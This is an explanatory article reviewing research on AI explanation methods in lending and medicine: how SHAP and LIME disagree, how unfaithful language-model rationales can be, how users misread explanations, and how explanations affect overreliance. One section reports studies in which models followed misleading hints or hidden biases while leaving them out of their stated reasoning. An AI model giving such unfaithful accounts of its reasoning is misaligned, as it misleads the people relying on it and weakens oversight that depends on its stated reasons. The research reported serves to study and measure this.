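The researchers then compared six methods on several kinds of data. One of their models was a neural network that predicted from seven inputs whether COMPAS, an algorithm that estimates the risk of reoffending, had rated a defendant as high or low risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic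 regression, so it may grow with the complexity of the model. But on photographs divided into regions, LIME and a version of SHAP produced very similar rankings.

Much of this disagreement may not be a contradiction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of the methods people compare calculate different quantities, as in the table above, so we should expect their results to differ. The paper recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and make the same comparison, which a developer can do but a loan applicant usually can't.

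In the more recent *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained a model on public data from 32,581 loan applications. The SHAP and LIME lists of the ten most important inputs overall had eight in common, but LIME's top input, whether the applicant owns a home outright, ranked eleventh in SHAP. The researchers ran SHAP on 100 applications and LIME on 50, so the choice of cases may explain some of the difference.

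Even a single method can give different answers on different runs, because the software usually relies on random samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that when researchers ran SHAP five times on the same cases, the leading input kept first place about 96 to 97% of the time on two datasets. On a third dataset, of credit records, the figure was only 70% when the software drew its reference sample at random and 80% with another sampling method.

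LIME may be even less stable. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. But SHAP's results changed more when the researchers replaced exact ages with age bands. They caution that this larger change may be partly due to how SHAP defines a contribution.

Somebody therefore has to choose which explanation people see. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to decide. The choice is more worrying when whoever makes it has something to gain. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank explaining a loan denial to a customer whose interests oppose its own. The bank could pick the most convenient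 of several defensible explanations without saying anything false.

In its white paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) doubts that after-the-fact explanations are reliable enough for official assessments or consumer protection. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, as Silicon Saxony notes in its summary, *BSI white paper on the explainability of artificial intelligence published*.

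### Reasons written by a language model

A language model generates reasons for an answer the same way it generates any other text, one piece at a time, based on its training and the text so far. The reasons may match the computation that produced the answer, or they may just be the reasons people usually give for such an answer.

Some systems use a language model only to put an attribution into words. Pratama and Tseng built one for their loan model. They gave a small language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, the most important inputs and their contributions, and instructed it to describe how these changed the risk. In one result they checked in detail, the applicant had asked for $92,000, equal to a year's earnings, and the loan model put the probability of default at 94%. The size of the loan made by far the largest contribution.

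The written rationale omitted the loan size. It listed the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a business venture as sources of risk, although the attribution showed that all three lowered it. The researchers suspect that the language model relied on its general expectations about borrowers instead of the numbers it was given. This was one case with one small model, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. Software could have caught the error by comparing the direction stated for each input with the sign of its contribution, and the researchers recommend running that check before anyone sees the text.

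When the language model makes the decision itself, there are no such numbers to check its explanation against. Researchers instead change part of the question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that part. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applied this method to medical exam questions. On one question, information about the patient's living conditions had by far the largest effect on the answer from Claude, Anthropic's language model, but its explanations omitted that information 84% of the time. This question was chosen to illustrate a failure. In another example, imaging findings had the largest effect on the answers of two models, and their explanations always mentioned those findings.

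Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took a similar approach on a larger scale. He gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 openly available reasoning models, which write out a long working text before they answer. Each question came with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young then searched the working text and the final answer separately for words related to the hint:

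| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Working text and final answer | 32.4% |
| Working text only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The final answer therefore left out the hint in about two thirds of the cases, so anyone who read only that answer would usually have missed the hint's influence. The working text often contained some sign of it. The share of cases in which only the working text mentioned the hint ranged from about 20% for one model to 95% for another. Mentions also varied with the type of hint. Models mentioned a professor's opinion in both the working text and the final answer 59% of the time, but mentioned following an earlier answer much less often.

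These figures are rough. A keyword search misses paraphrases and can count a word like "source" or "pattern" that has nothing to do with the hint. Some models might also have chosen the same wrong answer without any hint. The scoring method can change the result considerably. In *Lie to Me* (2026), another test with hints, one method rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and another 82.6%.

Researchers also disagree about what an omission means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful in what it does include, since any short account of a complicated process is incomplete. When models wrote several versions of their reasoning, the chance that at least one mentioned a professor's hint rose sharply. The researchers take this as a sign that the hint had influenced the reasoning all along and that the models mentioned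 it only some of the time. The rise was much smaller for some other types of hint, and the language model that checked for mentions was often wrong.

The distinction matters to researchers who want to know whether the reasoning is worth monitoring. It helps a loan applicant less, because she receives only one rationale. If it leaves out the main reason, she will try to fix the wrong problem, whether the text was unfaithful or merely incomplete. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tests for such omissions in hiring, university admissions and lending. In the lending test, a language model acted as a loan officer and approved or rejected made-up applications. The researchers report a trait as a hidden bias if it has a statistically significant effect on decisions but the model's reasoning rarely mentions it. They found such biases in the hiring test.

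### Predicting the AI's decisions

None of this shows that unfaithful explanations harm their readers. Readers might not notice small errors, or might learn enough from an imperfect explanation. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people in the UK and US who had at least a bachelor's degree. They measured understanding by forward simulation, in which a person sees a new case and its explanation and predicts the AI's decision without being shown it. In a task where nobody has prior knowledge, a person who does better than chance has probably learned something about how the AI decides.

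Participants looked at jagged curves that an AI supposedly sorted into Class A and Class B. Each curve contained an added peak if it was Class A or an added valley if it was Class B. The rest of the curve rose and fell at random by similar amounts, so the added peak or valley was hard to pick out. The explanation was a coloured heatmap that showed where to look, but participants still had to work out that a peak there meant A and a valley meant B.

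The "AI" was a rule the researchers had written themselves, so they knew the correct explanation and could make it wrong by an exact amount. For three groups, they shifted the heatmap sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch of the curve. A fourth group saw the heatmap in the right place. Its general appearance was the same for everyone. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's decision after each one, and then predicted its decisions on 20 more without feedback. Guessing would have been right half the time.

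| Correctness of the explanation | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants were about 15 percentage points less accurate with explanations that were 70% correct than with fully correct ones, and about 17 points less accurate with explanations that were 55% correct. Both drops were statistically significant. The small further drop from 70% to 55% was not, and the researchers could rule out a loss of 10 points or more between those levels. They see a possible threshold between 100% and 70%. Alternatively, participants at 70% may already have been close to guessing, with little accuracy left to lose.

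The result for explanations that were 85% correct was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower than with fully correct explanations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Slightly incorrect explanations may therefore reduce accuracy substantially or not at all. This uncertainty matters because competing explanation methods could plausibly differ in correctness by about that much.

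Even when the explanation was fully correct, many participants stayed near chance, although 23 of 51 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions. When the explanation was 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower correctness therefore seems to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

The study can't show why so many people failed with a correct explanation, but some of their descriptions suggest a possible reason. Across all groups, 23 participants described only the heatmap and not the curve underneath, for example by writing that the AI focused on the "hot areas". A patient looking at a saliency map on an X-ray could easily do the same. People who predicted the AI's decisions well did not always describe its rule correctly. Of the 23 people who correctly predicted at least 16 decisions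 from fully correct explanations, 12 described the rule correctly, 9 described a wrong one and 2 found no pattern. Some may have understood more than they could put into words.

Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. When explanations were fully correct, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When explanations were 70% and 55% correct, participants' predictions were barely better than guesses, but 40% and 37% still agreed. Participants who felt they understood more tended to predict somewhat better when explanations were fully correct, but this link was mostly absent in the other groups.

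One likely reason is that a misplaced heatmap looks as tidy as a correct one, and participants got no feedback during the test that would have exposed the problem. Most people who receive a real explanation don't get such feedback either. A lender that asks customers whether an explanation was clear could therefore get encouraging answers even if they learned nothing from it.

The experiment's tight control limits what it can show. Real explanation methods make messier errors than a shifted heatmap, so 70% correctness in this task does not correspond to a particular score for SHAP or LIME. Every group also received an explanation, so the study cannot show whether a badly misplaced heatmap is worse than no explanation or merely useless.

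### Wrong reasons for correct advice

*Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) did include people who got advice without an explanation. The researchers asked 160 people in the United States to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six practice images without help, then twelve more under conditions that depended on their group, and a final six on their own. For the middle twelve, one group of 40 worked without AI, another 40 received only the AI's answer, 40 received the answer with a correct explanation, and 40 received it with an incorrect one.

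The answers and explanations came from GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024. Its answers were always correct. In the group with incorrect explanations, the researchers prompted it to give reasons that did not fit the style it had named. For example, it might correctly identify a building as Art Nouveau but cite features of Art Deco as the reason.

| Support during the main task | Correct with support | Correct afterwards, without support |
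|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer with correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer with incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

With AI support, people who saw incorrect explanations scored 6.5 percentage points lower than those who saw correct ones (p = 0.021, after correction for multiple comparisons). Since the AI was always right, every mistake in these groups was a rejection of correct advice. People rejected it for 14% of the images with incorrect explanations and 7.5% of those with correct ones.

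The gap was larger once the AI was gone, at about 9 points, but the evidence for it is weaker. Spitzer and colleagues count the corrected p-value of 0.085 as significant, although it is above the usual threshold of 0.05. They interpret the result as a "misinformation effect", in which people learn the wrong features and keep using them. This is plausible and would be a serious problem for trainees who use AI while learning a job, but with only six images per person after the main task, the study is too small to settle the question.

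People who saw incorrect explanations did not score significantly lower than the answer-only group, either during the main task or afterwards. They may have missed out on the benefit of good explanations without doing much worse than they would have with advice alone. But when participants had to describe the three styles, those who had seen incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for the answer-only group (p = 0.046), which suggests actual harm. These scores are less certain because a language model graded the descriptions. Participants were not selected for any knowledge of architecture, and Baer and colleagues cite a bird-identification study in which incorrect explanations hurt non-experts most.

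"Incorrect" also means something different in the two experiments. Baer and colleagues made their explanations less faithful by moving the heatmap away from what had determined the AI's decision. Spitzer and colleagues made the reasons wrong about architecture, and nobody knows which features GPT-4o used to recognise a building. A rationale that described Art Nouveau accurately would have counted as correct in their study even if it had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, and participants might have learned just as much from it.

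## What readers wrongly conclude from accurate explanations

Readers can interpret every number in a faithful explanation correctly and still form a false belief by using it to answer a question it does not cover. This error, an out-of-scope inference, is harder to catch than a misplaced heatmap or an invented reason because nothing on the screen is wrong.

For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people to see how this happens. All nine had applied for a credit card, and none had formal training in machine learning. The participants studied the case of "Alex", who wanted a higher credit card limit. A small neural network had given him a score of 31, based on six inputs. They saw three explanations of that score, one at a time: a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a set of ICE curves.

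They tried to answer the same four questions with each explanation, although no single explanation gives enough information to answer all four. The questions were which three inputs had affected Alex's score most, whether the current value of a certain input had helped or hurt him, whether raising that input would raise or lower his score, and what he could change to reach 50.

Participants generally understood what each explanation did show. When it lacked the answer to a question, they rarely noticed and worked out an answer anyway:

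| Explanation | What participants inferred without support | How many of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Whether raising an input would raise or lower the score | 4 |
| Feature attribution | What Alex should change | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | Which inputs had mattered most | 7 |
| Counterfactual explanation | Whether an input's current value had helped or hurt | 4 |
| Counterfactual explanation | Whether raising an input would raise or lower the score | 1 |
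| ICE curves | Which inputs had mattered most | 9 |
| ICE curves | Whether an input's current value had helped or hurt | 6 |
| ICE curves | How the model treats other applicants | 9 |

Nine interviews can show that these errors occur and how people arrive at them, but not how common they are among bank customers.

### A minus sign read as advice

One participant treated negative contributions as instructions, reasoning that because three of Alex's inputs had contributed negatively, "their values were low and we need to increase them".

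The loan applicant's 5 missed payments contributed −9 to her score. The participant's rule implies that missing more payments would raise it. Nobody would draw that conclusion, because everyone knows that missed payments are bad. But for many inputs, readers don't already know whether more is better or worse, and some inputs are good only in moderation.

Suppose the lender also awards points for the number of credit accounts a person has. With *n* accounts, she gets 6*n* − *n*² points:

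| Credit accounts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

Half of the people in the reference sample have 2 accounts and half have 4, and both groups get 8 points. An applicant with 1 account and another with 5 each get 5 points, which is 3 below the sample average, so both see "credit accounts: −3" in their explanations. If each opens another account, the first gains 3 points and the second loses 5.

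The attribution is exact for both of them, but advice would have to compare each applicant's score with the score she would get at a different value. The size of a contribution is no better a guide. An applicant with 2 accounts sees a contribution of 0, which suggests that nothing needs to change, although a third account would earn her another point. An ICE curve would have shown all three applicants in which direction to change their value.

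### Changed inputs mistaken for important ones

Seven of the nine participants assumed that the inputs in a counterfactual explanation had mattered most to Alex's score. But the software that produces a counterfactual finds the smallest change to the inputs that would give a different output, and that change may not involve the main cause of the low score.

The second loan applicant has 1 year in work and 3 missed payments. He scores 33 and needs 39. If the lender counts a year of employment and a missed payment as changes of equal size, the smallest change that gets him approved is reducing his missed payments from 3 to 1, so his counterfactual doesn't mention employment. Yet in his SHAP attribution, employment contributed −10 points and missed payments only −3.

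Four participants also inferred an input's original effect from the direction of the suggested change. One said that if an input needs to increase, "it must have contributed negatively to the result before". The first loan applicant is a counterexample. Her 5 missed payments raised her score by 3 points relative to the sample of recently rejected applicants, who average 6. But her counterfactual has 3 missed payments instead of 5, so she might infer that her payment record lowered her score.

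### The steepest curve

All nine participants used the ICE curves to rank the inputs by importance. One said that the on-time payment rate had "the steepest curve so it affected the current result the most".

But slopes and contributions are different quantities, as the second applicant's two rankings showed. In the lender's original formula, missed payments have the steeper curve. Yet if an applicant has 2 missed payments, which is the average in the reference sample, they contribute nothing to the gap between her score and the average score.

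Steepness also depends on the chart's units and scale. If the lender plots employment in months, the slope falls from 2 points a year to a sixth of a point a month, although the model hasn't changed. Stretching or shrinking an axis can also make a curve look steeper than the one beside it.

Six participants judged whether Alex's current value had helped him by where it fell on a curve. A value at the peak looks like an advantage, but the curve does not show other people's values. Although 3 accounts earn the most points in the credit accounts example, the contribution is zero if everyone in the reference sample also has 3.

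Participants also added the gains from several curves to estimate the combined effect of several changes. Xuan and colleagues consider this a valid use of the curves, but it works only when the effect of each input doesn't depend on the others. When the lender also applies its 6-point penalty for short employment combined with many missed payments, the first applicant scores 27. Her employment curve shows a gain of 8 points for a fifth year, and her payment curve shows a gain of 12 for having 3 missed payments instead of 5. Adding both gains to her score gives 47, but she would actually score 41, because both gains include the removal of the same penalty, which the lender can remove only once.

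### From one applicant to everyone

All nine participants expected the trends in Alex's curves to hold for other applicants, because they assumed the AI applied the same patterns to everyone. This was a sensible guess, since one model scores all the applicants, and under the lender's original formula an extra year of employment is worth 2 points to each of them.

The guess is wrong if the model includes the penalty, because a fifth year in work then adds 8 points for an applicant with 5 missed payments and 2 points for an applicant with 3. Someone who sees only one applicant's curve cannot tell which kind of model produced it.

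Seeing more cases does not necessarily solve the problem. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, gave people a table of 16 loan requests, with SHAP values shown as red and blue shading, and let them load as many more sets as they liked. Six participants thought aloud. All realised that the inputs interacted, but they often misjudged how much. When an effect surprised them, some looked for an easily remembered rule, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and overlooked another input that contributed. Some said it was hard to tell when an unusual case reflected a general rule.

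Some readers also assumed that each input must always push the prediction in the same direction. For example, if two dependants raised the risk compared with none, they expected three to raise it further. When the explanations accurately showed cases that broke this pattern, these readers judged the AI to be illogical.

### A savings account that predicts repayment

Besides misunderstanding the model, people may assume that an input causes an outcome just because it predicts that outcome, as a reader of the asthma rule might.

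Suppose that 90% of high earners repay their loans and 60% of low earners do, whether or not they hold a savings account. The account makes no difference to anyone's repayment. But 80% of account holders are high earners, compared with 20% of people without an account. If a model knows about the account and not about income, its predictions will be:

$$\text{account:}\quad 0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 84\%$$

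$$\text{no account:}\quad 0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 60\% = 66\%$$

Both figures are correct averages. A low earner without an account might then read in a counterfactual explanation that a savings account would have raised her predicted chance of repayment from 66% to 84%. This is also correct, and if the lender approves anyone above 75%, opening an account will even get her the loan.

Opening the account leaves her real chance of repaying at 60%, but it raises the lender's estimate from 66% to 84%. She now has a debt that she is no better able to repay than before. The explanation would have looked the same if saving did make people more reliable borrowers.

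When people act on the advice, they also weaken the pattern it is based on. In an example with 1,000 account holders and 1,000 people without an account, 400 low earners from the second group open one. The 1,400 account holders now include 800 high earners and 600 low earners. About 77% of them will repay, but the model still predicts 84%.

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) ran two experiments with 364 people in total to test whether counterfactual explanations encourage this error. They had reason to expect an effect, because in everyday speech a sentence such as "if she had taken the other painkiller, she would have won the race" is a claim about causes.

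In the first experiment, 93 people from the UK and Ireland advised a friend called Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant, expensive haircuts and a penthouse apartment. One group of 30 heard nothing about AI. A second group of 31 learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group of 32 also read a counterfactual explanation for every factor, for instance that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

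For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people who had it to earn more. They also rated whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary. The two answers can differ. For example, most people would expect a penthouse tenant to be well paid, but few would advise Tom to rent a penthouse to get a raise.

| Comparison | Expectation that people with the factor earn more | Recommendation to act on it |
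|---|---|---|
| No AI against prediction only | Different (p = 0.03) | No significant difference (p = 0.74) |
| Prediction only against prediction with counterfactuals | No significant difference (p = 0.36) | Higher with counterfactuals (p < 0.001) |

Learning that an AI system used a factor changed how well people thought that factor predicted salary, but not their advice to Tom. Counterfactual explanations made people more willing to recommend action without significantly changing how predictive they considered the factors. This happened even though each explanation described only what the system "would have predicted".

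The explanations were invented, though, and rather extreme. Tom could supposedly have changed the prediction by changing any one of nine factors, even a plant, and few real models would behave like that. The second group was also told that it did not know how much each factor mattered, so this extra information, rather than the "if" form, may explain some of the difference. No group saw feature attributions, so the experiment can't show that counterfactuals are worse than other explanations in this respect.

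The second experiment, with the remaining 271 people, tested a correction modelled on health warnings and on research into misinformation. Participants learned that AI systems capture correlations, which are not necessarily causal. Tešić and Hahn conclude that this message can "attenuate" the effect of the explanations, but they don't claim that it removes the effect. Such a message is limited in any case, because a borrower who has been warned that correlation is not causation still doesn't know whether her savings account is one of the inputs that matter.

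### How often people notice the gap

In the earlier experiment with 200 people, Xuan and colleagues measured how often readers recognise that an explanation does not answer a question. The participants lived in the UK, and about 70% had no background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They saw explanations of a model that estimated a person's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI).

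One of the four types of explanation was a counterfactual. Another, feature importance, was a bar chart that ranked the inputs by their overall importance to the model, without showing whether each one raised or lowered the risk. The third was the model's architecture, either a formula with its weights or a decision tree. The fourth, a decision surface, showed how one person's result would change as two inputs varied, much like an ICE curve for two inputs.

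For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled the first statement but left the second one open:

| Explanation | Correct on stated content | What it left open | Recognised that it was open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | Whether the two inputs shown are the most influential | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | Whether raising certain inputs raises the risk | about 20% |
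| Counterfactual | 53% | Whether the two inputs named are the most influential | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | How much impact particular inputs have | about 27% |

The paper gives the 39% as a number but shows the other three results only in a chart, so the approximate values here are calculated from its regression coefficients. The same calculation reproduces the four printed numbers for stated content. The gap between stated and unstated content was statistically significant for every type of explanation.

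Guessing at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time. For three of the four explanations, participants seem to have done worse than that on the open statements, so many of them probably had a definite wrong idea. This may be partly because they were reluctant to choose "cannot infer". It was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it less than twice on average. Survey participants may expect every question to have an answer. Customers who look at a real explanation probably expect the same, and they have no list of options to remind them that the answer might be missing.

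Xuan and colleagues call comprehension a "double-edged sword" because they conclude that the explanations people understand best also mislead them most. The decision surface and the bar chart fit that conclusion, and participants rated both as easier to understand than the other two explanations. The model architecture does not fit it well. Participants understood it worst, but they were not significantly better at recognizing what it left open than they were with the decision surface or the bar chart. They were significantly better only with the counterfactual.

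The comparison between explanation types is also imperfect, because participants had to judge different statements for each type. In one counterfactual, for example, a person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29. Participants then had to judge whether the lower BMI alone would have been enough. It would not, but they could only work this out from a note that the change was the smallest possible. Reading a point off a decision surface takes less thought, which may explain some of the difference between 53% and 85%.

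The confidence ratings are more worrying. For all four explanations, people who answered correctly about stated content were more confident than those who didn't. But on unstated content, participants who correctly said they could not tell were less confident than those who drew an unsupported conclusion, although this difference was significant only for feature importance and model architecture. A loan officer therefore can't treat her confidence in her interpretation of an explanation as a sign that she is right.

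Personal characteristics made only a modest difference. People with more education did better on both kinds of content, but each step up a five-level education scale went with just 0.17 more correct answers out of four on unstated content. No other characteristic had a significant effect on unstated content, including a technical background and self-rated knowledge of machine learning. Only seven participants rated their knowledge as moderate or higher, so the study provides little evidence about people who know the field well, although data scientists misread explanations too.

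Some results for stated content are odd. Participants with a technical background averaged 2.74 correct answers out of four, against 2.46 for the rest, but within the technical group, scores fell as education rose. People who were better at reading graphs scored slightly lower. The paper also reports that people who had taken part in similar studies understood more, but they averaged 2.50, against 2.51 for the others. The benefit appears only in a statistical model that lets the effect of experience vary with education, so it is weak evidence that practice helps.

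### The feeling of having understood

People may overreach partly because they think they understand more than they do. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, someone may feel sure she knows how a bicycle works until she has to explain it. Chromik and colleagues looked for this illusion in their study of loan requests, which had 40 participants supervised by video and 107 who worked alone online.

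The AI combined 100 decision trees to predict the risk of default from seven inputs. Participants explored its predictions and the SHAP shading, then rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how the AI worked. They gave this rating again after describing the AI's behaviour in writing, after taking an eight-question test about its predictions, and after seeing their results. The online group also gave a rating at the start, when it had seen only predictions.

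| Stage | Supervised group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| After predictions without explanations | Not measured | 4.33 |
| After the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the AI in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online group feel better informed, but judging by the test, neither group seems to have learned much. Supervised participants answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and online participants 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guesses. Most of the questions asked for one of five ranges of risk, and participants missed by only about one range on average. Between the first rating after the explanations and the last one, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group lowered their rating of their own understanding. The online group ended up less confident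 than before it saw any explanation.

Putting their understanding into words was enough to make the supervised participants lower their ratings significantly. The online participants, who spent less than half as long exploring the explanations, hardly changed their ratings until they saw the results. If this holds elsewhere, asking a customer to describe an explanation in her own words may expose a gap in her understanding, but only if she takes the task seriously.

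It is less clear how much of the illusion came from the explanations. Nobody took the test without them, so the study doesn't show whether they made people's predictions better or worse. Doing poorly on a hard test would probably make anyone rate their own understanding lower. Still, participants in the heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues also misjudged how much they had learned.

### Why seeing every explanation did not help

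Showing readers the answer they want does not necessarily correct their errors. In the second part of the 2026 interviews, the nine participants saw all three explanations of Alex's score on one dashboard. Together, the explanations answered all four questions, but participants still made many of the same errors as before.

Participants tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for everything. One ranked the inputs by their ICE curves, found that the attribution seemed to agree, and took this as confirmation that the curves show importance. The two loan applicants show why this check is unreliable, since missed payments have the steeper curve for both but make the larger contribution only for the first.

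Another participant believed that the number of loans had helped Alex because it was at the peak of its curve. The participant saw further proof in the counterfactual, which did not include an increase in that number. A third participant could not make sense of the increases and decreases in the attribution and ignored it, though it was the only one of the three explanations that could show what had helped or hurt Alex.

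Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", after a term from software engineering. Every explanation hides some detail about how it was made, but it is leaky only for questions outside its scope. An applicant doesn't need to know how the software drew an ICE curve to see from it that another year of work would raise her score. But if she wants to know which input mattered most, she needs to know that the software varied one input at a time and never measured what her current value contributed. The curve doesn't show this, so she makes an assumption about how it works and reasons from that.

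On this account, the dashboard failed because it gave participants the missing answers without changing their assumptions, and they interpreted the new explanations through those assumptions. The evidence comes from examples, not a count of corrected answers. All nine participants had also formed their views from single explanations before they saw the dashboard, so someone who starts with all three explanations might do better.

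In the last part of the interviews, participants asked a chatbot questions, and it replied with a suitable explanation but did not tell them why the one they had been using could not answer the question. One participant read about feature attributions and still thought that the inputs in a counterfactual must be the important ones. Another was confused to see that the ranking for the model as a whole differed from the ranking for Alex. The researchers then built a version that points out the unsupported step before offering another explanation, and it did better in an online test with 316 people.

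## How explanations change reliance on AI advice

People who misread an explanation may still make the right decision. What counts for the bank and its customers is whether the loan officer accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Two rates measure this:

$$\text{overreliance} = \frac{\text{wrong advice accepted}}{\text{all wrong advice}} \qquad \text{underreliance} = \frac{\text{correct advice rejected}}{\text{all correct advice}}$$

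Suppose a system advises a loan officer on 100 loans and is right about 80 of them. If she accepts 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations, her overreliance is 40%. If she rejects 12 of the 80 correct ones, her underreliance is 15%. Neither rate means much alone, since an officer who rejected all advice would have no overreliance. Overreliance is also easy to confuse with the share of all cases that end in an accepted error, which is only 8% here because the system is seldom wrong.

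### From "there is a reason" to "the advice is right"

Suppose the system recommends rejecting a loan applicant and gives 5 missed payments as the main reason. The officer finds the reason sensible and rejects the loan. She has checked whether missed payments are a good reason to reject applicants in general, but not whether this applicant would have repaid. The reason would have looked just as sensible if the advice had been wrong.

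Some people follow an AI's advice without judging the reason it gives. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked participants how they had used advice from an AI called Marvin. One wrote, "I went with Marvin most times." Of 409 sampled answers, 13% mentioned following the AI when the participant could not decide. The researchers compare this to the psychological finding that people assume a speaker is truthful unless something makes them suspicious. They also suspect anchoring, the tendency to rely on whatever information comes first. An officer who sees a recommendation and its justification before looking at the file may never form her own view to compare them with.

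Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, doubt that such biases make overreliance inevitable. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the benefit of getting the answer right, though not necessarily consciously, and accept the advice unchecked when checking takes too much effort.

### When an explanation is evidence

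A convincing explanation is evidence for the advice only if wrong advice would have been less likely to come with one. Suppose again that the advice is right 80% of the time. The officer finds the explanation convincing in 90% of the cases where the advice is right, and in 80% of the cases where it is wrong. When she sees a convincing explanation, the chance that the advice is right is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.72}{0.88} \approx 82\%$$

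She knew before reading it that the advice was right 80% of the time, so the explanation has told her almost nothing. If wrong advice came with a convincing explanation in only 30% of cases, the result would be quite different:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.72}{0.78} \approx 92\%$$

The difference is even larger when the explanation fails to convince her. In the 80% version, the advice is still right about 67% of the time, so unless she knows something else about the case, she should accept it whether or not the explanation convinces her, and the explanation cannot improve her decision. In the 30% version, advice with an unconvincing explanation is right only about 36% of the time, so if there are two options, she should choose the one the system didn't recommend.

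A user cannot tell from a single case which kind of system she has. She would need to see many explanations of wrong advice and know that the advice was wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how people respond to a cue that carries no information about whether AI advice is right. In its experiment, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, a language model, gave them an overall judgement. Half of the participants also saw two separate judgements, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the technical details. The researchers selected the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate judgements agreed. Seeing them agree should therefore not have changed anyone's confidence in the advice.

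Seeing that the judgements about a car agreed still made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted 80.0% of the correct advice, compared with 70.8% among people who could not see the agreement, and rejected only 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5%. When the judgements conflicted, showing the conflict made practically no difference.

The participants reasonably treated agreement as a sign of reliability, since two independent appraisers who agree are usually more reliable than one. But here both judgements came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake twice. Nobody told the participants that agreement therefore meant nothing, and they got no feedback that could have taught them this.

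### How average accuracy can hide harm

Suppose the bank adds explanations to the system that gives correct advice on 80 of 100 loans. The officer now accepts 92% of the correct advice, up from 85%, and 60% of the wrong advice, up from 40%. She can only approve or reject a loan, so she makes the right decision whenever she overrides wrong advice.

| Out of 100 cases | Without explanations | With explanations |
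|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 68 | 73.6 |
| Correct advice rejected | 12 | 6.4 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 | 12 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 8 |
| Right decisions in total | 80 | 81.6 |

With explanations, the officer accepts 50% more errors than before. She has also become worse at telling good advice from bad, as the gap between her acceptance rates for the two has shrunk from 45 percentage points to 32. A bank that looked only at the last row would miss both changes and conclude that the explanations work.

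Accuracy rises because correct advice is four times as common as wrong advice. Each extra percentage point of correct advice that she accepts makes up for four extra points of wrong advice:

$$0.8 \times 7 - 0.2 \times 20 = 5.6 - 4 = 1.6$$

With a system this accurate, even a cue unrelated to the case will raise people's average score if it makes them agree with the system more often, whether the system is right or wrong.

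With explanations, the officer rejected correct advice in 5.6 fewer cases and accepted wrong advice in 4 more. The explanations left the bank worse off overall if accepting wrong advice costs it more than 1.4 times as much as rejecting correct advice.

### Reasons that persuade either way

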